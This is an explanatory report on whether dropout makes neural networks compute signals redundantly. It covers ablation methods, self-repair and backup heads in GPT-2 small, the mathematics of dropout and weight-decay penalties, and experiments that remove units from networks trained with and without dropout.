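# Does dropout make neural networks compute the same signal redundantly?

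## What redundancy means and how removing parts of a network tests for it

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function built from many small ones, called units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layers before it. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network performs its task, but nobody assigns a job to any particular unit. Researchers who want to know what a unit or layer contributes therefore often remove it from the trained network and measure what goes wrong, a method called ablation.

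Removing part of a trained network, called ablation, often does little harm, even when the part looked important. One explanation is redundancy, meaning that the network computes the same thing in more than one place. Dropout, a training method that switches units off at random, may cause this redundancy, because a network that relied on any single unit would keep failing during training. This explanation is plausible but harder to check than it sounds, because at least five different arrangements inside a network can make an ablation look harmless, and only one of them is duplicated computation.

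### A model that lost three important parts

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each token of the text (a word or a piece of one), the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it, so the final list is the total of everything the layers wrote. The model has twelve attention layers with twelve attention heads each, 144 in all, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The layers in between, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), are ordinary layers of units. At the end, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

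Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which heads GPT-2 small uses to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary". They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. They found three late heads, called "name movers", that copy "Mary" straight into the output and push it toward the right name more strongly than any other heads. When they removed all three at once, the score fell by 5%.

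After the name movers were removed, other heads wrote the name. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight most influential, called them backup name movers, and guessed that dropout had produced them. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like the name movers, two copy both names about equally, one mostly copies the wrong name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. So half of the backups were not running the computation that they apparently replaced.

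### Dropout, for units and for layers

At each training step, dropout sets each unit's activation to zero with probability $p$, independently of the other units, and divides the surviving activations by $1-p$. This division keeps each activation's average unchanged. For example, with $p = 0.5$, an activation of 2 becomes 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages to 2. After training, no units are dropped.

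Stochastic depth does the same to whole layers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, introduced it for image classifiers in which, as in a transformer, each block of layers adds its output to a running total. For each small batch of training images they drew a random subset of blocks to skip, and a skipped block simply passed its input along:

$$H_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(b_\ell\, f_\ell(H_{\ell-1}) + H_{\ell-1}\big)$$

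Here $H_\ell$ is the running total after block $\ell$, $f_\ell$ is what the block computes, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_\ell$ is 1 if the block survives and 0 otherwise. The chance of survival fell linearly from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, so a network with 54 blocks trained with about 40 of them on average. At test time all the blocks run, and Huang and colleagues multiply each block's output by its survival probability. Dropout's division by $1-p$ makes the same correction during training instead. Huang and colleagues wanted to make very deep networks faster and easier to train; tolerance to missing layers would be a side effect. Layer dropping and LayerDrop are other names for the same idea.

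### What to put in the removed part's place

The layers after a missing part still need an input, so every ablation replaces the part's output with something else. Zero ablation puts in zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value, because later layers may depend on a part's average output as a kind of constant. They preferred mean ablation, which puts in the part's average over a reference set. Their reference set used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a head outputs some name but not which name. Resample ablation puts in the value that the part takes on some other input. The part really does produce that value, but a single draw can be unrepresentative, so researchers usually average over several.

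These choices do more than add noise. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models judging statements true or false, and for each true statement they built a false twin. That gives a scale for any replacement value $v$. If $m$ is the midpoint between a unit's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the activation on the twin minus the activation on the original, the dose is

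$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and $-1$ gives the unit the activation of the opposite case. Suppose a unit has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so its neutral value is 2. Zero ablation on the true statement sets the activation to 0, which is a dose of $-2$. This injects an exaggerated version of the opposite signal, when the experimenter meant only to delete the original. The same procedure will give a different dose on the next pair of statements.

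### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

An attention head's addition to the residual stream affects the output directly, as part of the final sum, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separate these effects in *The Hydra Effect* using definitions from causal inference. The direct effect of changing a part is the change in the output when every other part keeps its value from the undamaged run. The total effect is the change when everything downstream is recomputed, which is what an ordinary ablation measures.

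Calculating the direct effect in a transformer takes little computation. Just before producing logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, a step called normalisation. If we hold the scaling factor fixed, each logit is a weighted sum of the stream's entries, so we can calculate the head's share of it directly.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers in a model with 7 billion parameters. One would expect it to be at least as large, because taking out an important part should remove its own contribution and also disrupt whatever depended on it.

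Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the discrepancy into a measurement:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the change in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated, and the second is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5, ablation reduces that effect to roughly zero, so $\Delta\text{DE} \approx -0.5$. The logit would also drop by about 0.5 if nothing else changed. If it drops by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) \approx 0.3$, which means that downstream changes compensated for about 0.3 of the lost 0.5.

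Despite its name, self-repair is calculated by a subtraction that counts any downstream change, whatever the cause, including a shift in the normalisation factor, which no head or unit computes. The result can also be negative. For a head that was helping, Rushing and Nanda interpret a negative value as downstream breakage, meaning that later parts perform worse because of the removal. Most importantly here, self-repair does not detect duplication. If two identical heads each add 0.5 to the same logit, removing one lowers the logit by 0.5 and self-repair is zero.

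### Five ways for an ablation to look harmless

A toy network with two parts, A and B, shows the differences. The input carries a signal of size 1, $y$ is the output, and removing a part means setting it to zero.

Under duplication, A and B both output 1, and a later step takes the larger of the two. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an OR gate. The output changes only if both parts are removed. If the network added A and B instead, which the paper calls an ADDER gate, removing A would halve the output. Copies therefore protect the output only where a later step discards the surplus.

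Distributed coding spreads the signal over many units. If a hundred units each carry a hundredth of the signal, removing one unit removes 1% of the signal, even though no unit is a copy of another.

In the backup case, A outputs 1, while B outputs 0 when A is working and 1 when A is missing. A counterweight looks similar from outside, but it opposes A instead of replacing it. In an example adapted from Rushing and Nanda, A adds 1 and B subtracts 0.7 of whatever A adds, so the output is 0.3. Removing A also removes B's opposition, so the output drops by 0.3 instead of the 1 expected from A's direct effect.

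The remaining possibility is that A had no effect on the output. Its activation may follow the signal perfectly, which makes it look important to anyone recording activations, but if later steps give it no weight, the network was using only B's signal.

| Arrangement | Output | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | B's own output before and after A is removed | Remove A with B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
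| Duplication | $y = \max(A, B)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1, then 1 | 0 |
| Distributed coding | $y = A + B$ | −0.01 | −0.99 | −1 | 0.99, then 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Backup | $y = A + B$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0, then 1 | −1 |
| Counterweight | $y = A + B$ | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.7, then 0 | −1 |
| A did nothing | $y = B$ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1, then 1 | 0 |

Freezing B means holding it at the value it had in the undamaged network. Removing A while B is frozen gives, by definition, the change in A's direct effect, so self-repair is the "Remove A" column minus the last column. Self-repair is 1 for the backup, 0.7 for the counterweight and 0 for everything else.

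Freezing therefore identifies the two cases in which B responds to the damage. B's output then distinguishes them, since it rises from zero if B is a backup and from below zero if B is a counterweight. Joint removal reveals duplication, because removing either part alone does no harm but removing both severely damages performance. Under distributed coding, removing one part causes only a small loss, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of removing a part that did nothing. Separating these cases requires removing more and more units and checking whether the small losses add up.

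In the backup row, removing only B changes nothing, so someone who runs only that test could reasonably but wrongly conclude that B is useless. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measuring more carefully does not solve this problem. It constructs a case in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, and differ only after the primary part has been removed.

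### The tests on a real circuit

Gong and colleagues ran all three tests on the name movers of GPT-2 small. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct effect from 0.57 to 1.68. With the name movers removed, holding the backups at their outputs from the intact network lowered the score by a further 0.57 (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

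That is decent evidence for backup, but it is less clear-cut than the toy case. These heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not dormant. The freezing test also needs a control, because freezing any eight heads may do some harm. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a spread of 0.37. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) control for this by also freezing heads that barely responded to the damage and comparing the results.

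Joint removal also requires researchers to guess which parts belong together, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and far more sets of three or more. Removing more heads doesn't always do more damage, either. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all 144 heads lowered the score less than ablating only the 26 that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the task. Some of the other 118 must, on balance, have been pushing the output away from the right answer once those 26 were ablated.

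The hardest distinction in practice is between a backup, which switches on when another part fails, and a counterweight, which responds in proportion to that part all along. Ahmad and colleagues raise a real objection to the older evidence, which is that an ablation compares only two states, with part A intact and with it removed. Any two points lie on a line, so the comparison can't show whether part B is a backup or a counterweight. They instead weaken A gradually. If B is a backup, its output should stay at its resting value at first and then rise, whereas a counterweight's output should follow a straight line. They mostly found straight lines, on the true/false task and in seven of the ten heads that they could test in GPT-2 small, and concluded that the supposed backups are counterweights.

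This disagreement is partly about words. Ahmad and colleagues count B as a counterweight whenever its contribution rises as A's signal falls, even if B contributed nothing in the intact network. A head whose contribution rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as A's signal falls would be a counterweight in their sense but a backup in the table above. Their lines are good evidence against a sudden switch. In the table's sense, though, B is a counterweight only if it was already opposing A in the intact network, which has to be measured separately.

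### Sufficient or necessary

The claim that dropout causes redundancy could mean that dropout is sufficient for redundancy or that it is necessary, and the two need different evidence. Dropout is sufficient if training with it makes a network more redundant than an otherwise identical network trained without it, so testing this requires matched pairs of networks. Dropout is necessary if redundancy doesn't appear without it, so a single redundant network trained without dropout would disprove this.

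Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Even if a network trained without dropout compensates for damage, it is still quite possible that dropout produced the backups in GPT-2 small. And if dropout clearly adds redundancy in a matched pair, that does not show that dropout explains the redundancy of a model trained under several other pressures as well. Both questions also have to be asked separately for each arrangement in the table, because dropout could reliably produce distributed coding without ever producing a duplicate. An experimenter who measured only how well the network performed after losing a few units could not tell which arrangement it had.

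## What the mathematics of dropout rewards

Dropout is usually justified as a way to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several other specific units. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network fits accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. They attributed overfitting partly to co-adaptation. Dropout often removes the other units that a co-adapted unit depends on, so each unit has to be useful with whichever units remain.

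Suppose the correct output is 1, and unit A contributes 10 while unit B contributes −9. The total is right only while both units are present. Training with dropout pushes the network away from this co-adaptation, but the network could remove it with or without redundancy. A could contribute 1 by itself, which would make it useful alone, or A and B could contribute one half each, which would make them redundant copies.

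The 2012 paper partly supports each reading. Hinton and colleagues compare dropout with naive Bayes, a classifier that trains each input feature separately to predict the answer and then multiplies the predictions together, so this comparison is about features that are useful alone. But their closing analogy sounds much more like redundancy. They compare dropout to sexual reproduction, which on one theory makes organisms robust because they achieve the same function "in multiple alternative ways".

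Two years later, in *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) considered whether a network might protect itself by making many copies of each unit. They called this "a poor solution", for the same reason that replica codes, which repeat every symbol, are a poor way to send a message over a noisy line. Better codes mix the symbols, so that each transmitted symbol helps to protect several others. Dropout's inventors expected the units in a layer to learn different things from each other, so their view doesn't support the claim that dropout produces duplicates.

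Srivastava and colleagues' evidence was mostly pictures. They trained two autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input), each with 256 hidden units, on handwritten digits, and used dropout with $p = 0.5$ in one of them. The two reconstructed new digits about equally well. Individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, but didn't seem to detect anything meaningful in the other. This is decent evidence that the units became more useful individually, although the researchers judged it by eye. They didn't count how many units detected the same stroke, so the pictures don't show whether dropout made units duplicate one another.

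### The expected loss under dropout

The simplest case that one can solve exactly is a linear readout, which predicts a number $y$ by adding up unit activations $x_i$ with weights $w_i$. Let $m_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ survives a training step and 0 if dropout removes it. The prediction is then

$$\hat y = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{1-p}\, w_i x_i$$

Each factor $m_i/(1-p)$ has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. Dropout treats the units independently, so their variances add. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction:

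$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = \Big(y-\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

The first term is the loss without dropout, and the second is a penalty that dropout adds. Srivastava and colleagues derived the equivalent formula for linear regression with dropout on the inputs.

With $p = 0.5$ the factor $p/(1-p)$ equals 1, so the penalty is the sum of the squared contributions. For the co-adapted pair above it is $10^2 + 9^2 = 181$. For A alone it is 1, and for the two halves it is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Breaking up the co-adaptation therefore lowers the penalty by 180, and copying lowers it by another 0.5.

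More generally, put one signal $s$ into $k$ identical units and give each a weight of $1/k$. The prediction doesn't change, but the penalty becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot k\left(\frac{s}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s^2}{k}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $s^2$ for a single unit and $s^2/4$ for four copies. Splitting the signal equally among the four units gives the smallest possible value, because a sum of squares with a fixed total is smallest when all the terms are equal. This holds separately for every input. So in the narrow case of a single output that can draw on $k$ units, the mathematics favours duplication, with all $k$ units following the same signal.

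Extra copies lower the penalty because they make fluctuations in the readout's output smaller on average. They also raise the chance that at least one of $k$ copies survives, which is $1-p^k$. At $p = 0.5$, this rises from 50% for one unit to about 94% for four. But one surviving copy is not enough for a readout that adds its inputs. With four copies and $p = 0.5$, each surviving copy contributes $s/2$ after rescaling, so the output is right only when exactly two survive, which happens 6 times in 16. When three or four survive, the output is too large.

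These copies feed an ADDER gate, so removing one of the four after training would lower the output by a quarter. The 94% figure applies only to an OR gate.

The benefit of each extra copy also shrinks quickly. At $p = 0.5$, the second copy lowers the penalty by $s^2/2$, the third by $s^2/6$ and the fourth by $s^2/12$. Each copy uses a unit that could have carried a different signal, so training might well produce no more copies than the dropout rate makes worthwhile.

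### Comparison with weight decay

Weight decay, another common training penalty, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Many networks train with both dropout and weight decay, so it matters whether weight decay encourages or discourages copying. The following comparison is a short calculation done for this report, not a published result.

Suppose $k$ identical ReLU units carry a positive signal $s$ from one input to one output. Each unit has a positive incoming weight $a$, a positive outgoing weight $b$, and no other parameters. The output equals $s$ if $kab = 1$. The weight decay penalty is then $k(a^2+b^2)$. Since $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$, the penalty is at least $2kab = 2$, with equality when $a = b = 1/\sqrt{k}$.

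| Copies $k$ | Best weights $a = b$ | Weight decay cost | Dropout penalty ($p = 0.5$, $s = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.0625 |

The weight decay penalty is the same for any number of copies, while the dropout penalty keeps falling as the number of copies grows. If training uses both, weight decay does not discourage the copying.

This result assumes that weight decay applies equally to both layers and that training can adjust both weights. If the incoming weights are fixed at 1 and only the outgoing weights count towards the penalty, the penalty is $k(1/k)^2 = 1/k$, and weight decay favours copying just as dropout does. In a deeper network, weight decay can instead discourage copying. If a network has $k$ copies of a chain of three weights, with no connections between the chains, the lowest possible penalty is $3k^{1/3}$, which rises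 from 3 for one chain to about 4.8 for four.

The dropout and weight decay penalties differ because dropout acts on a unit's contribution, which is a product. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the contribution unchanged and changes only the weight decay penalty. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) reports a related contrast in deep ReLU networks, where dropout training, unlike weight decay, is insensitive to the scale of the input features.

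### Classifiers and confident predictions

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out the penalty for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, with dropout on the input features. For linear regression they confirmed that dropout amounts to weight decay after each feature has been rescaled to a standard size. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability $q$ of one of two classes, turned out to be more interesting. Its penalty is approximately

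$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_n q_n(1-q_n)\sum_i w_i^2 x_{ni}^2$$

where $n$ runs over the training examples. The new factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for a prediction of 99%. The same weights therefore cost roughly 25 times less on an example where the model is confident. (The true discount is probably smaller, because Wager and colleagues found that their approximation underestimates the penalty for very confident predictions.)

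A classifier can therefore also lower the penalty by becoming more confident instead of spreading out its evidence. A feature that is rare but decisive when present can keep a large weight. In a simulation, Wager and colleagues mixed 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, with 1,000 useless ones. On test examples where a useful feature was present, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with weight decay.

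A footnote in the paper is in tension with the idea that dropout prevents co-adaptation. According to the footnote, dropout doesn't favour every rare and informative feature, only those "positively co-adapted with other features" so that together they produce a confident prediction. The penalty discourages features that cancel each other, like the 10 and the −9, but it can encourage features that agree. Features can agree without being duplicates, since two different clues can point to the same answer. And because the features in these models are given in advance, training can only decide how to weight them, not create copies.

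### Equal units and fewer signals

A network with a hidden layer can create copies. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied the simplest such network, with one hidden layer of $r$ units, no nonlinearity, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. The dropout penalty is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\|u_i\|^2\,\|v_i\|^2$$

where $v_i$ is the list of weights coming into unit $i$, $u_i$ is the list of weights going out, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a list treated as a vector. The product $\|u_i\|\|v_i\|$ measures how much influence the unit has. Mianjy and colleagues proved that at every global optimum all units have equal influence. For autoencoders that use the same weights coming in and going out, they proved it for every local optimum too, however low the dropout rate.

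The proof relies on the fact that training can replace a linear network's hidden units with mixtures of them without changing what the network computes. For example, an autoencoder might have two hidden units whose weight vectors are at right angles and have squared lengths of 3 and 1. At $p = 0.5$ the penalty is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. Replacing the two vectors with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt 2$, leaves the network's function unchanged but makes both squared lengths 2, which lowers the penalty to $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$.

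These two units have equal influence but carry different blends of the two signals. The penalty may not distinguish copies from blends at all. Suppose four hidden units have to carry two equally strong, uncorrelated signals to two separate outputs. They could hold two copies of each signal, or they could hold the first signal, the second, their sum and their difference, with suitable weights. Both arrangements reach the lowest possible penalty, and removing any single unit causes the same squared error in both. They differ only when two units are removed. Removing both copies of a signal erases it, while removing any two of the blended units does less damage. Equal influence therefore describes how evenly the network spreads its signals, and distributed coding satisfies it as well as duplication does.

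Mianjy and colleagues also showed how low the penalty can go for a given function:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1}{r}\Big(\sum_j \sigma_j\Big)^2$$

The singular values $\sigma_j$ are the strengths of the separate signals that the network passes from input to output. The factor $1/r$ reflects the same benefit of spreading as the $1/k$ in the readout. The squared sum puts all the signals under one penalty, so a weak signal can add more to the penalty than it takes off the ordinary loss. The optimal network leaves out such a signal. Dropout therefore favours linear networks of low rank, which carry few separate signals.

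Low rank and copying are compatible, because dropping one signal frees a unit to carry a copy of another. Suppose the task calls for two signals with strengths 4 and 0.5, the network has two hidden units, and $p = 0.5$. If each signal has its own unit, the total loss, including the penalty, is at least 8.13. The theorem gives an optimum of 5.58. At that optimum, the network drops the weak signal, shrinks the strong one from 4 to 2.67, and splits it evenly between the two units, which are now copies of each other.

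How strongly dropout favors fewer signals depends on the dropout rate and the number of units. With two units, the weaker signal survives at $p = 0.5$ only if it is more than a third as strong as the other, and at $p = 0.1$ only if it is more than a nineteenth as strong. With 20 units and $p = 0.5$, the optimum keeps both signals in the example, at strengths of about 3.80 and 0.30. The prediction of fewer signals has some empirical support. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measured fewer distinct features in networks trained with dropout.

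Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, reached the same penalty from a different problem. They approximated a table of data by the product of two smaller matrices and dropped matching columns of the two at random, so each matching pair corresponds to a hidden unit. Duplicating every column and dividing all the entries by $\sqrt 2$ leaves the product unchanged but halves the penalty, and repeating this drives the penalty toward zero. Cavazza and colleagues call this pathological, which is reasonable because they wanted a compact factorisation. It is also the most direct result on redundancy in the literature discussed here, since it shows that copying every unit always lowers the penalty if the dropout rate is fixed and size is unlimited.

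The title of their paper is therefore a little misleading for ordinary networks. To get a low-rank regulariser when the number of columns can grow, they had to raise the dropout rate with it. Under their rule, a dropout rate of 10% for one column rises to 53% for ten columns and 95% for 160. They tested this on a noisy matrix whose underlying rank was 10. The adjustable rate recovered the right rank, whereas a fixed rate of 10% had little effect on the rank. *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017) also concludes that dropout at a fixed rate does not limit the number of columns and favours more of them.

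Ordinary dropout uses a fixed rate in a layer of fixed width, which is the case that Mianjy and colleagues solved. In that case dropout does push toward low rank, with a strength proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the width. In a layer of a thousand units with $p = 0.1$, the factor in front of the squared sum is about 0.0001, so this term is unlikely to cause much pruning unless the layer is narrow or the dropout rate is high.

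### Nonlinear units

Mori and Mignacco extended the analysis to nonlinear units in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025). They studied a network with one hidden layer that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from noisy examples, and derived equations that exactly describe its training when the number of inputs is very large. In their basic case, the teacher has one hidden unit and the learner has two.

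Both of the learner's units come to follow the teacher's single unit with or without dropout, so the redundancy comes from having a spare unit. Each unit's weights consist of a part that matches the teacher and a random error. Without dropout, the two units always train on the same examples and pick up similar errors, which reinforce each other in the output. When Mori and Mignacco dropped each unit 32% of the time, the units often trained separately, so their errors became less alike and partly cancelled. Making the two near-copies less similar in this way improved generalisation, even though each unit received fewer updates and so matched the teacher less closely than without dropout.

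Another of their results comes closer to showing that dropout causes duplication. They gave the learner as many hidden units as the teacher and a low learning rate. Without dropout, the learner's units all first learn roughly the same blend of the teacher's units, and later each specialises in a single teacher unit. Above a critical dropout rate, the blend becomes stable and the units never specialise.

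Since only the dropout rate differs, this comparison can show that dropout is sufficient to produce redundancy. The redundancy is odd, though, because the learner has enough units to reproduce the teacher exactly but fails to separate them, rather than solving the task and then adding spare copies. The setting is also narrow, with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and a fresh example at every step. Transformers have many layers and use attention, so applying the result to them would be a guess.

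### What the calculations leave out

The formula $s^2/k$ doesn't include what is lost by adding a copy. In a real layer, a copy takes the place of something else, which was the objection about replica codes. But people who use dropout often provide spare units. Srivastava and colleagues recommend dividing the best width for a network without dropout by the probability of keeping a unit, which doubles the layer at $p = 0.5$.

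Dropout made the activations in their autoencoder sparse. The average activation fell from about 2.0 to 0.7, and few units were strongly active on a typical image. This is hard to reconcile with the readout calculation, where the optimal arrangement has every unit contributing a little for every input. The few active units could still include copies, but the signal was clearly not spread over the whole layer.

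The penalties derived above also describe only the average over all the ways of dropping units, while training samples one of them at a time. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated the two in controlled experiments on deep networks. They found that the randomness of the updates has a regularising effect beyond that of the change in the average loss. Mori and Mignacco's equations follow the training process and so include this effect, but the theorems about linear networks describe only the optimum of the average loss.

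The most important thing missing from a theory with a single hidden layer is the backup, a part that stays inactive until another part fails. Units in the same layer all compute from the layer below and get no information about which of their neighbours dropout has removed, so one can't act as a backup for another. In a deeper network, part B can receive the output of part A and become active when that output is missing.

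A rough calculation suggests that dropout would favour a backup over two copies whose outputs are added. Suppose dropout removes A and B independently with probability 0.5 each, the target is $s$, and the trained weights absorb the rescaling. If A and B are copies and the output adds them, the expected squared error is at best $s^2/3$. If B instead supplies $s$ only when A is missing, the output is wrong only when both are missing, and the expected error is $s^2/4$. Two copies followed by a step that takes the larger value also reach $s^2/4$. So once a network has several layers, the expected loss no longer favours duplicates over backups, and these theorems do not predict which of the two training will produce.

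## Removing units from networks trained with and without dropout

If dropout makes a network redundant, the network should keep working when researchers switch off some of its units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. A single direction is the activation of one unit, or of one fixed linear combination of units. The paper is mainly about generalisation, meaning how well a network does on examples it did not train on, and only a small part covers dropout.

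Morcos and colleagues studied three image classifiers: a multilayer perceptron trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer residual network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. In the convolutional networks, they treated each feature map as one unit.

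They switched off units in random order, a few more each time, and measured accuracy at each step. This gives a cumulative ablation curve, which starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance accuracy. They repeated this with ten random orders. In the digit network they removed units from every layer, and in the other two only from the last three layers. They set the removed units to zero because setting them to their average activation did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network.

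### Memorising networks break sooner

Morcos and colleagues trained some of the networks on shuffled labels. These labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can get them right only by memorising each image. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on the training images. On all three datasets, the memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer removals, although networks trained with more wrong labels did not always lose it sooner. Adding random noise to every unit gave the same result on digits and CIFAR-10, the two datasets where they tried it.

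Their explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit a unit the network uses. A network that uses few of its units could therefore be robust without any redundancy. Removing ten of a network's 100 units at random misses every unit it uses about 58% of the time if it uses 5, but less than 0.1% of the time if it uses 50.

The link between robustness and generalisation also appeared in networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best tolerated the removal of more units than the five that generalised worst. In another 192 networks, covering 96 combinations of training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new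 images.

Results about dropout are harder to interpret because dropout often improves generalisation. A network trained with it might tolerate the removal of units for the same reason that other well-generalising networks do, whatever that reason is.

### Enough copies and no more

Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout should protect a network against the removal of units only up to the dropout rate. A memorising network with spare capacity could copy the information in one direction into several others, and would survive unless dropout removed all the copies at once. But training encourages only the minimum number of copies needed to withstand the dropout rate. If an experimenter removes a larger fraction of the units, the network should depend heavily on the few that remain.

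As a rough estimate, dropout at rate $p$ removes all $k$ copies of a signal at once with probability $p^k$. Keeping this probability at 1% or less requires two copies at $p = 0.1$, three at $p = 0.2$ and four at $p = 0.3$.

For a single signal, this predicts a gentle decline. With two copies, the signal survives 75% of the time when half the units are gone. The decline is steeper if each answer depends on many signals. If a memorised answer needs 100 signals, each with four copies, and a fraction $q$ of the units is removed, at least one copy of every signal survives with probability $(1-q^4)^{100}$. This is 99% at $q = 0.1$, 44% at $q = 0.3$ and 0.2% at $q = 0.5$.

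To test the argument, Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on correct labels and on fully shuffled ones. All the networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell steeply in the networks trained on shuffled labels and much less in those trained on correct labels. The dropout rate made little difference to the robustness of the networks trained on correct labels.

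This comparison has no network trained without dropout, so it can't show that dropout made any of these networks more robust. With correct labels, the networks were similarly robust at all three dropout rates, which could mean either that dropout had its full effect by 0.1 or that it had no effect.

The evidence for shuffled labels is better, because accuracy began to fall soon after the fraction of units removed passed the dropout rate used in training, whichever rate that was. This pattern is decent evidence that dropout caused the effect, even without a comparison to networks trained without dropout. Morcos and colleagues did train digit networks without dropout for their other experiments, but for 640 passes through the data, compared with 5,000 for the dropout networks. Comparing the two sets would mix up the effects of dropout and training time.

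### Batch normalisation and the missing comparison

Morcos and colleagues contrasted dropout with batch normalisation, which switches no units off but rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread across a batch of training examples. They trained four convolutional networks with batch normalisation and four without it on CIFAR-10, and those with it were consistently and substantially more robust to the removal of units. They concluded that batch normalisation discourages reliance on single directions in general, while dropout does so only up to the dropout rate used in training. However, they tested dropout on perceptrons trained on digits and batch normalisation on convolutional networks trained on photographs, so this isn't a like-for-like ranking of the two methods.

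El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020), in *AL2*, compared networks of the same architecture, including one trained with neither method. They trained convolutional networks from the same starting weights on digits with 75% of the labels wrong. They also tested their own method, AL2, which penalises large activations in the last layer before the classifier and increases the penalty during training. After training, they set a growing share of that layer's activations to zero and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A network whose accuracy stayed perfect however much was removed would score 100.

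| Training method | Test accuracy, epoch 100 | Area, epoch 100 | Test accuracy, epoch 700 | Area, epoch 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 35.4 | 25.8% | 15.2 |
| Batch normalisation | 74.7% | 35.1 | 25.6% | 15.6 |
| Weight decay | 88.9% | 39.5 | 25.6% | 15.4 |
| Dropout | 96.1% | 81.7 | 55.4% | 41.4 |
| AL2 | 95.3% | 77.8 | 68.5% | 47.7 |

Dropout made the network much more robust, only partly because the undamaged network was more accurate. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the area was about 85% of the undamaged test accuracy with dropout and about 42% with no regulariser. Batch normalisation made almost no difference, so the benefit that Morcos and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to every task.

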